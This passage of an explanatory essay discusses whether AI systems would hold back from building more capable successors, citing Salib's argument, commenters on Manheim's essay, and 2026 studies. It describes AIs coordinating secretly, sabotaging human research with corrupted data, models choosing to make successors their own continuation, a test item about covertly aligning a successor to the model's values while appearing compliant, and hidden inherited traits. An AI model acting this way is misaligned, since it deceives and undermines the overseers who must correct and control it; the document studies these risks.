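Salib also argues that AIs could coordinate to hold back more easily than people can. They might show one another their code, exact copies could predict each other's choices, and at first there would be few of them to coordinate. They might even secretly sabotage human research by corrupting data or producing false results. But Salib acknowledges that showing code helps only if the other AI can understand it, which is doubtful for systems whose goals are in their weights. The agreement would also have to include each new model from every company, while the companies trained their models to break it.

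Competition could override caution among AIs much as it does among people. Another commenter on Manheim's essay suggests that an AI might build a stronger successor because it expects a rival company's AI to do so anyway. Training would also favor AIs that believed their alignment methods were good enough. A third commenter replies that more capable AIs will understand the danger better, which should make it easier for them to agree to hold off. Even if that is right, the first AIs able to build successors may not be the ones that understand the danger best.

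### How models treat their successors

Models already help to build their successors. Salib noted in 2024 that GPT-4 could readily explain the danger one AI might pose to another, yet later models have written most of Anthropic's code and helped to double its pace of progress. Being able to explain the risk has not stopped them from helping, although they have mostly worked under human direction.

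*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a series of hypothetical choices given to open-weight models. In one, the model had developed a much more capable successor and would be retired once the successor was running. Ordinary models nearly always chose to have the successor follow the human operator. In another scenario, they were slightly more willing to hand over to an unrelated system than to an identical copy, which we wouldn't expect if they feared rivals.

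The answers changed after the researchers trained the models on statements about what "I" refers to, none of which expressed a preference. Models that had learned to identify with their model family, their goal or their preferences chose to make the successor their own continuation a little under half the time. Models that had learned to identify with their exact weights or with a single running process still mostly left the successor under the operator's control. Every option involved a successor that already existed, so the experiment can't show whether a model would refuse to build one. The models also never had to act on their choices.

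These results suggest a different danger from the one Salib describes. An AI that sees its successor as a continuation of itself has less reason to avoid building it and more reason to influence its goals. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests for this kind of misaligned behavior with a question that gives a model the option of secretly aligning its successor to its own values while making the successor appear to follow the official specification.

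A successor can also inherit traits without any such plan. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes three chains in which each model was trained on the previous one's output and a trait was still present after ten generations. One tenth-generation model showed the trait under its usual instructions but not without them, so a developer could easily overlook it. In earlier experiments, this kind of inheritance required the two models to share a starting network or behave alike. It is therefore more likely when a company fine-tunes an existing model than when it trains a very different one from scratch.
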